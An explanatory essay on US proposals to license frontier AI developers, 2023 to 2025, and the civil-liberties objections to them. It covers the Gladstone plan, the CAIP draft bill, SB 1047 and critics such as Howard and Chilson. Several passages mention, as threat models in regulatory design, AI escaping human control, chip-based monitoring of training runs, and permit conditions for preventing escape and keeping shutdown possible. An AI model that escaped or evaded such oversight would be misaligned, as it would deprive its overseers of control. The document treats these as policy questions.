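# Civil-liberties objections to licensing frontier AI developers in the United States, 2023 to 2025

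## What did the licensing proposals ask of AI developers?

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get government permission before it trains or releases the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The idea reached the US Senate in May 2023. Within a year, two senators, a State Department contractor, a Washington advocacy group and a California legislator had each proposed licensing or something close to it. Opponents called the proposals authoritarian and said they would censor computer code, give officials emergency powers with too few checks, and put sales of computing power under surveillance. The proposals differed more than their shared label suggests, so whether the charges are fair depends on what each one would have required.

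### Models, weights and thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual example in early 2024, but it no longer qualified by 2026. Because "near the highest level" is a poor legal test, drafters usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating open-weight models, which Microsoft (2026) says "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among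 the companies that have published weights, though not always those of their most advanced models.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Drafters measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The best-known threshold in the American debate was 10^26 FLOP, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used to decide which developers had to report to the government. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, cited an estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, then the most famous model, so the threshold was nearly five times that estimate.

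The threshold of 10^26 operations looks much lower now. Meta expected to have 350,000 H100 chips, then Nvidia's leading AI processor, by the end of 2024. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's essay calculated that half of them could perform about 10^27 operations in a year, or 10^26 in about five weeks. By this rough estimate, a training run of a size that was far beyond GPT-4's in early 2024 could be done in 2026 in a few weeks on part of one company's older hardware.

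Better hardware therefore pushes more models over a fixed computation threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation and stay under the threshold. Other commenters on the essay raised this second problem, and one added that a legal limit would itself give researchers a reason to use less computation. A threshold written into a statute can therefore cover models that nobody worries about and miss some that people consider worrying.

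### Four kinds of rule

The lightest rule in these debates is a duty to notify, and Executive Order 14110 is the clearest case. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The reports covered training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. As Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry. A company that had filed its report could continue its work. Even so, Republican officials and libertarian commentators questioned whether the statute gave the president this power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025,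 as Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan* records.

Self-certification requires more of the developer, which has to carry out certain tests or precautions and then attest in writing that it has done so. Officials can punish a false statement or a skipped step, but the developer still judges its own model and decides when to release it.

Under liability after harm, a court can make a developer pay if its model causes an injury that the law covers, and a criminal statute can add a prison sentence. The developer files no form and needs no official's approval. Liability ranks above self-certification in this order because the sums can be large enough to change what a company is willing to build. A company that fears a ruinous judgment might hold back a model that a licensing office would have approved, but the decision remains the company's.

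Prior approval makes an activity unlawful until a public authority allows it. Under a duty to notify, a duty to certify or a liability rule, a developer that has met its own obligations can go ahead without a response from the government, but under prior approval it must wait for one. Only prior approval is therefore strictly a licence, whatever a bill calls it. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association, made the same distinction in 2026 when it described a federal draft built on private audits as something other than licensing, because no agency could veto a release.

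Bullock and colleagues distinguish between licensing hardware, licensing the creation of a model and licensing its dissemination. A government could require any one of these licences without the others. They concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, which is one reason the proposals were written as frameworks and draft bills for lawmakers.

The timing of a licence also explains much of the constitutional argument. A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops expression before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which sets out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, classifies limits on open model release as prior restraints, so opponents of licensing are not the only ones who use the classification.

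### From testimony to draft bills

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave licensing its most prominent early endorsement on 16 May 2023, in testimony before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. He proposed licensing and testing requirements that would apply before developers release their models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. No statutory text accompanied the proposal. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a new federal AI agency.

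The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, released an outline on 8 September 2023. The outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted victims to be able to sue, and wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.

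The outline contains no compute threshold and extends well beyond frontier models. It also does not specify whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to release one, or to be in the business at all. The condition about testing before deployment suggests release, but a statute would have to say so explicitly. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal a year later. In 2025, the two senators introduced a different bill, which would require federal testing before release.

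### The Gladstone action plan

The most far-reaching proposal came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. The State Department commissioned the work under a $250,000 contract, and the company published its plan, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. In it, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that advanced AI could become a weapon of mass destruction or escape human control. They asked Congress to create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and grant licences. They also proposed civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. The first page states that the views are not those of the United States government.

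TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that, under the scheme, developers would need the agency's permission to train a new model above a set level of computing power, and again to deploy it. Training above a higher level would be illegal, which is stricter than licensing because developers could not apply for permission. The agency could raise this upper limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

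The main dispute came to be over where to set the compute thresholds. Harris and colleagues reasoned from a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matches the current best. Their worked example aimed for 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Mowshowitz, who read the detailed proposals, reported tiers starting at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, with the top tier considered too risky for anyone to develop for now. GPT-4's training compute, an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, falls in the top tier, so the thresholds, taken literally, would have outlawed training models that were already on sale.

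The Gladstone side replied that the thresholds should not be taken literally, since they were all examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent ones. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that readers will treat any number in such a document as a proposal. He did not oppose licensing, and he thought the tiered structure sensible and put the lowest realistic ceiling at 10^27. The correction rebuts the charge that the plan was meant to ban GPT-4. It also means that the agency would have chosen the ceiling, the most consequential number in the plan.

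Harris and colleagues' proposal on open-weight models went further than any other of the period. TIME reported that it called on authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris told the magazine that the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways around this recommendation. Users who have the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and a developer who later discovers a danger cannot recall the copies. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sympathized somewhat with the concern but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe.

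The authors also suggested that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, since better algorithms could defeat limits on computing power. They conceded that this might harm the American industry and prove unworkable. This is arguably the most troubling item in the plan for free speech, because a research paper is clearly expression, while whether model weights count as expression is debatable. Mowshowitz, who agreed with much of the plan, thought this proposal went too far.

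He also disliked the name "emergency powers", though he wanted the powers to exist. As he described them, officials could suspend licences, order a company to halt certain capabilities or take precautions, and, in extreme cases, impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for economic losses if the action later proved unjustified.

Allen told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs. In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) still called on Congress to explore licensing and liability. The following month, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but kept the option of restricting them for future models.

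### The two texts that drew the most fire

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, turned similar ideas into model legislation. Its *Model Legislation* (2024), dated 9 April 2024, offers congressional offices a Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, centred on permits, to use in whole or in part. CAIP openly drew on Gladstone's action plan. An earlier page, CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), matches the bill to the part of the plan that covers the new agency and liability, but notes that the group did not agree with every suggestion in the plan. Congress never enacted the draft.

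California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was less demanding than the CAIP draft, though critics often discussed the two together. It relied mainly on developers' own safety plans and attestations, backed by liability. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The table starts with SB 1047, the one text that rested on something less than prior approval, and lists the others by date.

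| Proposal | Date | Author | Kind of rule | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Scott Wiener, California Senate | Self-certification, with liability | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Senate testimony | May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Prior approval | No statutory text |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Two US senators | Prior approval, with liability | Congress did not enact it |
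| Gladstone action plan | March 2024 | Gladstone AI, for the State Department | Prior approval, with liability and outright bans | Congress did not enact it |
| CAIP draft | April 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Prior approval, with liability | Congress did not enact it |

None of these proposals became law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list that runs to August 2026, includes only one enacted federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Even without a licensing law, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the practice de facto licensing.

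## Why did critics call AI licensing authoritarian in 2023?

The charge that AI licensing is authoritarian developed in the summer of 2023, before there was a bill to criticize. Its main target was a white paper published that July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments would have to oversee frontier models and that this oversight might eventually include licences. The 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and critics noticed that some of them worked for companies that would hold the licences.

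### What the white paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues started from three difficulties. A model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not predict or detect. Users keep finding ways around the safeguards on a released model. Capabilities also spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. In February 2023, for example, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

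The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" concluded that regulation has to begin before a model reaches the public. It proposed that experts, companies and civil society write safety standards, and that regulators learn about frontier projects through registration, reporting and audits. The measures it described for making developers follow the standards ranged from voluntary certification, the mildest, through a supervisory authority with power to fine companies, to licensing, the strictest.

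The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" hedged its licensing proposal heavily. A company might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and "potentially" another to develop one. The development licence could require protecting the weights against theft and assessing risks before each new training run. The paper reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. It said that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively, and its authors knew of no broadly capable model that yet had the capabilities they feared.

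They also listed the risks of licensing, which could centralize power in the licensed companies. Governments' power to block models could be abused by "narrow political interests, as well as corrupt or authoritarian regimes". Regulators who depend on industry for expertise could end up serving it, a failure known as regulatory capture. Officials might also stretch the definition of a dangerous capability over time.

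The authors suggested remedies for the commercial risks, such as subsidies for small developers and waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. They acknowledged the danger of abuse by the state but left the safeguards for later, mostly asking questions, including where the authority should sit and what checks it would need. They nevertheless concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action.

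### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, had read the white paper before its release. One of its authors, Yonadav Shavit, even helped him strengthen his critique. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay for its "basic truths". Its core comes down to four steps:

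1. No developer can make a general-purpose model safe in every use, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that nobody can misuse.
2. A government that insists on safe models must therefore control who may build them and who may hold the weights. Everyone else gets a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. To enforce that control, the government must monitor computing, and eventually personal computers too.
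4. The few people with full access to the models gain power over everyone else, including the governments that should be regulating them.

If every step in the argument is correct, a policy adopted for safety leads to surveillance and rule by a small elite. Howard applied this argument to a world where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalled well short of that, he thought licensing would be unnecessary and might let a few companies capture a valuable market, but that society could tolerate this outcome.

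The easiest step to accept is that a developer cannot make a model safe in every use. Anderljung and colleagues made much the same point themselves, writing that a company and a propagandist can use the same skill at writing copy and that the developer often cannot see which of them is asking. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) excerpted, compared a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

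But the white paper did not require a model to be safe in every use. It would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm above what people could already do without it. A model that passed its assessment would face no extra restrictions on deployment. Howard argues that because nobody can guarantee a model's safety, nobody would be allowed to use it directly, but this doesn't follow if the regulator tolerates some misuse. His argument is more convincing for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because almost no misuse would be tolerable and safeguards do little once the weights are public.

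Advocates of licensing openly accept Howard's second step, control over building and holding models, for models that dangerous. Markus Anderljung said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that once researchers find that a training method produces such a model, regulation should mean "you can't develop those kinds of models".

Howard wanted the law instead to punish misuse, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and harden that infrastructure, for example by securing machines that print DNA. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a model can do harm before its release, because thieves can steal it and companies use it internally and test it on outsiders well before they sell it. They also argued that rules on use do little to restrain criminals and hostile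 governments.

The point about internal use seems right, since training and use overlap in practice. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) replaces his earlier distinction between "development" and "usage" with one between "release" and "deployment", where release means giving the weights and code to somebody else. The new distinction better supports a civil-liberties argument, because giving information to other people looks much more like speech than running a data centre does.

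The charge of authoritarianism rests mostly on the monitoring of computing, which is the weakest step in the argument as Howard stated it. He quoted Shavit's warning that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would mean policing citizens' use of their own computers. But in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a monitoring system meant to avoid this. It would track large quantities of specialized chips, which would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights for inspectors to retrieve. Shavit specified that the system "does not curtail the use of consumer computing devices".

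Howard replied that this leaves a gap, because gaming computers contain the same kind of processor that developers use for training, and volunteers could pool them over the internet, as they had for the scientific project Folding@home. He gave no example of a leading model trained this way. He also claimed that only bombing data centres and surveilling all computers globally could "ensure" the compliance that the white paper sought. That is true only if compliance has to be perfect. Governments license medicines without monitoring every home, and they accept that some people will make drugs illegally. The white paper contains no plan for surveillance through chips, as Howard acknowledged in a footnote.

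Advocates of licensing who believe that a single unlicensed model could cause a catastrophe will find it hard to be as relaxed about evasion as a drug regulator is. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a compute threshold could fall over time as algorithms improve, and each reduction would bring smaller developers under supervision. They considered some minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, because others could train those models further.

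The white paper did say that if millions of people could build frontier models, it might make more sense to regulate use and defend against misuse. But a future regulator would not have to agree. Howard's surveillance argument is therefore more persuasive as a prediction about where licensing could lead than as a description of the white paper.

Howard expected full access to a model to be far more valuable than access to a chatbot. Those who hold the weights can adapt the model, study its workings and use it to build the next one. If people got most of their information through a company's secret model, the company could shape what they believe and censor whatever it chose. He thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He said the white paper failed to address this imbalance of power. Its current text acknowledges the danger of centralization, but only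 in a short paragraph.

Howard's warning that only a privileged few would have full access is in some tension with his other arguments. He also argued that models are easy to copy, that hundreds of companies could afford the $100 million or so that a model like GPT-4 might cost, and that attempts at control are therefore "pointless and ineffective". If hundreds of companies and most governments have full access, it is not limited to a few. His answer was that the rich and the unscrupulous would get the models while everybody else went without. That is coherent, but much of the inequality would then come from the cost of training, which exists with or without a licence. Licensing would add to it mainly by removing open-weight models, the one route to full access for people who do not have $100 million.

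Whether that loss is worth bearing depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. Howard expected defenders to gain more, because most people mean no harm and more experts with access would spot more threats. Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between offence and defence among their open questions, and neither side had the evidence to settle it in 2023. If attackers gain more, Howard's remedy is most dangerous when AI is extremely powerful, which is the case he was writing about.

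### Chau's reading of the white paper

The writer Brian Chau went further in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World. He read the white paper as an admission that people affiliated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, had independently concluded that "total authoritarianism is necessary". Chau promised to prove this with verbatim screenshots, but his case depends heavily on his own interpretations, several of which do not match the paper.

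| Chau's gloss | What Anderljung and colleagues wrote |
|---|---|
| The "unexpected capabilities problem" means that people can easily use machine learning to innovate | Dangerous capabilities can arise without the developer predicting or detecting them |
| The "proliferation problem" means that people have a First Amendment right to share models | Criminals and hostile governments could soon obtain dangerous capabilities |
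| The authors directly say that they want regulatory capture | Regulatory capture is a risk, and institutions should limit the influence of private interests |
| All the evidence of harm is hypothetical | Much of it is, but one cited experiment used a drug-discovery system to identify over 40,000 potentially toxic molecules |

Chau ends with a line in quotation marks that begins "Totalitarian crackdowns are necessary". The line is his own paraphrase of what he says effective altruists had previously left unsaid and were now saying openly. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned authoritarian regimes as a danger that a licensing system would have to guard against.

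Despite his title, the plan he described was also not totalitarian in any ordinary sense of the word. He observed that it targeted AI and hardware companies and "at least" left out normal users, and he praised it as competent.

Two of his complaints have some basis in the white paper. It defines frontier models by what they *could* do, so a developer could fall under the rules before anybody had shown that its model was dangerous. Chau also feared that the state would capture the licensed companies and make them censor individuals, as he believed it had done with social media. The white paper lends this fear some support because its examples of dangerous capabilities include producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation. To refuse a licence on that ground, an official would have to decide which messages count as disinformation, and companies waiting for approval would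 have good reason to adopt the official's view.

### The practical objection

On 10 June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a different case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, and that governments would find it harder to catch them as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44.

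Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was Falcon, then among the most capable open-source language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers generally pay less. Falcon was not a frontier model, so a licence with a high compute threshold would not have covered it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that such a licence might be more feasible but thought it would gain "a few years of time" at most.

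Delaying open release by a few years may be worthwhile. Anderljung and colleagues compared such a delay to how security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it. The delay's value depends on how defenders use the time.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licensing to concentrate the industry. If thousands of products relied on one model, a single flaw would affect them all, and a job applicant rejected once by the model might be rejected everywhere. A handful of providers would decide what people could discuss with their chatbots. They saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way. This was easy to suspect in 2023 because Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, and Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed him.

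Most of this is an argument that licensing would fail, not that it would be wrong. If engineers invented a cheap and reliable way to detect every large training run, the practical objection would be much weaker. But a civil libertarian would be at least as worried as before, because the government could then enforce its decisions about who may build and publish models.

Kapoor and Narayanan bring these objections together in discussing enforcement. They wrote that as training costs fall, monitoring data centres would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures", and that even a licence limited to the most powerful models would need extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. Their surveillance argument is stronger than Howard's because it depends only on training costs continuing to fall, not on volunteers with gaming computers.

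Other critics worried about administration. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict existing agencies' work. It favoured incident reporting and outside audits overseen by the government, neither of which requires developers to wait for permission. These alternatives also matter to the civil-liberties case, because a licence is hard to justify if a milder rule would give the same protection.

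### Licensed industries and speech

Supporters of licensing answered the charge of authoritarianism by saying that democracies routinely license dangerous activities. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Even research sometimes needs approval. American law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and admit inspectors.

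The authors also expected the rules to cover few companies. One option was a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Executive Order 14110 later used, and a company that could pay for that much computation could probably pay for compliance too. They added that regulation moves power from private companies to governments that answer to the public. They cited a January 2022 poll of Americans in which 52 percent of respondents supported advance approval of certain AI systems by a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

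This is a good answer to the claim that licensing is tyrannical in itself, but it is less convincing as evidence that licensing suits AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argued that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, fits frontier models badly. The product being regulated is harder to define for a model than for a medicine, and regulators also face harms whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Anderljung and colleagues themselves admitted that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Without agreed tests, more of each decision would rest on individual officials' judgement, and that discretion is a large part of what civil libertarians object to.

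The comparison is even harder to defend if models are speech. An airline needs permission to carry passengers and a drug company needs permission to sell pills, but neither needs permission to publish an article about flying or chemistry. If publishing model weights is expression, a licence to release them is a licence to publish, and aviation's good safety record does little to justify it. Whether weights legally count as expression is unsettled. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection, but that this "does not foreclose regulation".

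The comparison with other licensed industries may hold up better for some kinds of AI licence than for others. It holds up fairly well for a rule that makes a company guard its model weights against thieves, because that rule regulates security, much as the rules for pathogen laboratories do. It is weakest when a researcher needs an official's approval before posting weights online for anybody to download.

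## What did the Center for AI Policy's draft bill contain, and did its critics describe it correctly?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote this kind of approval into a full draft bill in April 2024. The bill would have required a company to get one federal permit to hold the weights of a powerful model and another to release the model to users. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the draft "shocking in its authoritarianism" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an essay that also attacked SB 1047. Jason Green-Lowe replied for CAIP in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the essay was "deeply misleading". Chilson got several details wrong, but his complaints about Congress and the courts were largely accurate, and Green-Lowe did not answer them in his letter.

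### The group behind the draft

CAIP was a small organization. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, lists a team of three, including Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Green-Lowe as legislative director. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants, a rapid grant-making programme, and from private donors. CAIP registered as a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that can lobby more freely than a charity, and told donors that their gifts were not tax-deductible.

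Chilson presented the draft as the work of a rich movement, in which effective altruists had put hundreds of millions of dollars behind the people he called AI doomers. He was right that CAIP was connected to that movement, but the group received little of the money and was already short of funds at its launch. Green-Lowe, by then executive director, later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that traditional donors had declined to keep the group going. Green-Lowe warned that it would have to close within 30 days without new money, and CAIP did shut down.

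The Center for AI Policy had posted the draft on its website by 11 March 2024, about four weeks before the formal announcement. In the group's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal with the risk themselves, so Congress had to monitor and regulate them.

### Tiers and permits

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through the draft clause by clause, skipping parts he took for boilerplate, and quoted the most disputed provisions in full. He favours permits for dangerous models and admired much of the drafting, so his criticisms are hard to attribute to hostility. He relied on Google's chatbot Gemini for section 6, which covers the agency's rulemaking power, until Chilson drew attention to it.

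The draft would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, nearly the name Gladstone AI had proposed. The president would appoint its administrator, subject to Senate confirmation, a step Chilson's essay leaves out. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz thought these limits, which resemble the waiting periods in the 2023 white paper, might be too harsh.

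The agency's powers over a model depended on its tier:

- **Low concern.** The model used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run. Its developer owed the agency nothing.
- **Medium concern.** The model used at least 10^24 FLOP and had a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Its developer had to register the training plan and test the model every month.
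- **High concern.** The model had at least one such capability, or its capabilities were at or very near the frontier. Its developer needed permits.
- **Extremely high concern.** The agency would define this tier within 12 months of the law's passage and write the conditions for deployment within 30 months.

The FLOP figures were only starting points, since the agency could change the technical definitions. For the top tier, the agency would have to consider whether a developer had mathematical proof that its system was "robustly aligned" (would reliably act as intended) and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no system that powerful could meet such conditions with existing techniques. The top tier therefore worked as a ban, and the draft let officials decide later where the ban would start.

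A high-concern model needed separate permits at four stages.

| Permit | What it covered | What the agency would weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware; a substantial addition needed a new permit | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One specific system; a feature missing from the application needed a new permit | Predicted capabilities and why they were safe, a plan to halt if the predictions failed, safeguards against the model escaping |
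| Model weights | One specific set of weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limits on access by people without permits, how dangerous the weights were |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users; a substantial change to either needed a new permit | Evidence of alignment, traceability, ability to monitor the system and shut it down, risk of catastrophic misuse |

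The draft let existing systems continue without new permits. For other systems, the paperwork could be heavy, because a company that regularly improved its model would have to reapply regularly. It was also unclear what counted as a new feature. Mowshowitz asked Gemini and got the speculative answer that even a button for clearing the chat history might count, while a change that made the model faster might not. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence of what a statute means, but Mowshowitz also thought the clause needed refinement.

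The agency would score each application and update its scoring rules at least once a year. It could require outside audits, limits on computing power, watermarks or liability insurance. The agency would then randomly assign three judges, all appointed by the administrator, to decide within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. A company that lost could appeal to a board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts.

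These are substantial protections for an applicant. Mowshowitz thought they were excessive because they gave companies several attempts at approval, and he considered approving a dangerous model the worse error.

The bill made it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly break a permit's conditions or knowingly lie in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this created an odd incentive for developers who expected a refusal, since they would risk a much lighter penalty if they never applied. He defended the long sentences, arguing that prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or outright defiance.

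Developers would also face strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, with exceptions for good-faith errors. If several companies were responsible, any one of them could have to pay for the whole harm, and the bill explicitly ruled out open-source publication as a defence. Mowshowitz, who supports civil liability in principle, thought this version probably went too far.

### A model that crosses the line

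A company planning to train a general-purpose model with 3×10^24 FLOP would start in the draft's medium-concern tier, because that is three times the lower threshold, though only about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. The company would have to register its identity, the most computation it will use, the model's purpose and where it will train the model, including any cloud services. It would also have to report benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found a strange requirement for a model that did not exist yet. At this stage the draft requires only notification, so training could begin.

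Each month the company tests the model on benchmarks the agency has chosen. In the third month the model scores 82 percent on one of them. The limit is 80 percent on any listed benchmark, so the company has to report the result and stop training, however badly the model does on the others. The model is now in the high-concern tier, and the company needs permits to continue.

The panel has 60 days to decide, though the draft recognizes that the agency may lack the capacity to meet that deadline. Meanwhile the company cannot train the model further, and it now needs a separate permit for the half-trained weights it holds. If the panel refuses and the company resumes training anyway, the people responsible risk at least ten years in prison.

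A single test score can therefore turn a duty to notify into a licensing regime in the middle of a project. The company knows the limit in advance, which is a point in the draft's favour. But it cannot know whether the panel will let it finish, and it may have spent most of its training budget by the time it needs the panel's permission.

The monthly test would also have constrained slow developers more than fast ones. Half of Meta's H100 chips could complete a run of 3×10^24 FLOP in about a day, by a rough estimate, so training would end long before the first monthly test. A smaller company that needed half a year for the same run would have to stop as soon as a test result exceeded the limit.

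### Weather forecasts, open-source users and chips

Chilson wrote that the agency would govern a wide range of AI, "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the draft "explicitly exempts" benign systems such as weather models. But Mowshowitz described the draft as listing weather forecasting, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators, among the uses that should qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Unlike an exempt developer, who could ignore the agency, a developer eligible for the form would have to find out that the law applies, file the form and answer for what it contains.

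Chilson was therefore right that the agency's authority extended to weather forecasting, but Green-Lowe described the burden more accurately. A weather model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start in the low-concern tier, where its developer had nothing to file, and applicants on the fast track paid no fee. Chilson's readers could easily have concluded that forecasters faced the same process as the developer of the next GPT. Mowshowitz worried that the list was too generous, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a developer's stated purpose may say little about that. Even he mistakenly called these systems "exempt" just after describing the form.

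The two men also disagreed about open-source software. Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking false. His reasons were that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to disadvantage them.

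Neither reason rebuts the criticism. A project can be free of fees and still have to check who its users are. The better reply would have been that the bill made customers' identities one factor in scoring a permit for high-concern weights, so an ordinary open-source project had no duty to check them. Mowshowitz was not sure the factor covered end users even for those permits. He read "customer" as the holder of a deployment permit and hoped the drafters meant the same.

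For a high-concern model, though, the draft was stricter about open release than Chilson's description suggests. Another factor in the weights permit was whether the applicant limited access to people who also held permits, which open release makes impossible. The deployment factors were even less favorable to open release. Mowshowitz counted failures on five of the eight, including tracing a model's use, keeping it out of particular countries and shutting it down.

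The draft told officials to weigh the benefits of open development and to make "no automatic determinations". Mowshowitz, who wanted open release banned at this level, found that instruction almost comic, since he could not see how a model could fail so many tests and still deserve a permit. If he was right, Green-Lowe's assurance of fair treatment would have done little for open-weight developers, who most needed it, because the same rules could apply to everyone and still be impossible for them to satisfy.

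In his third correction, Green-Lowe said the emergency powers could last two months without the president's approval, not six, as Chilson had said. He did not answer the essay's other charges.

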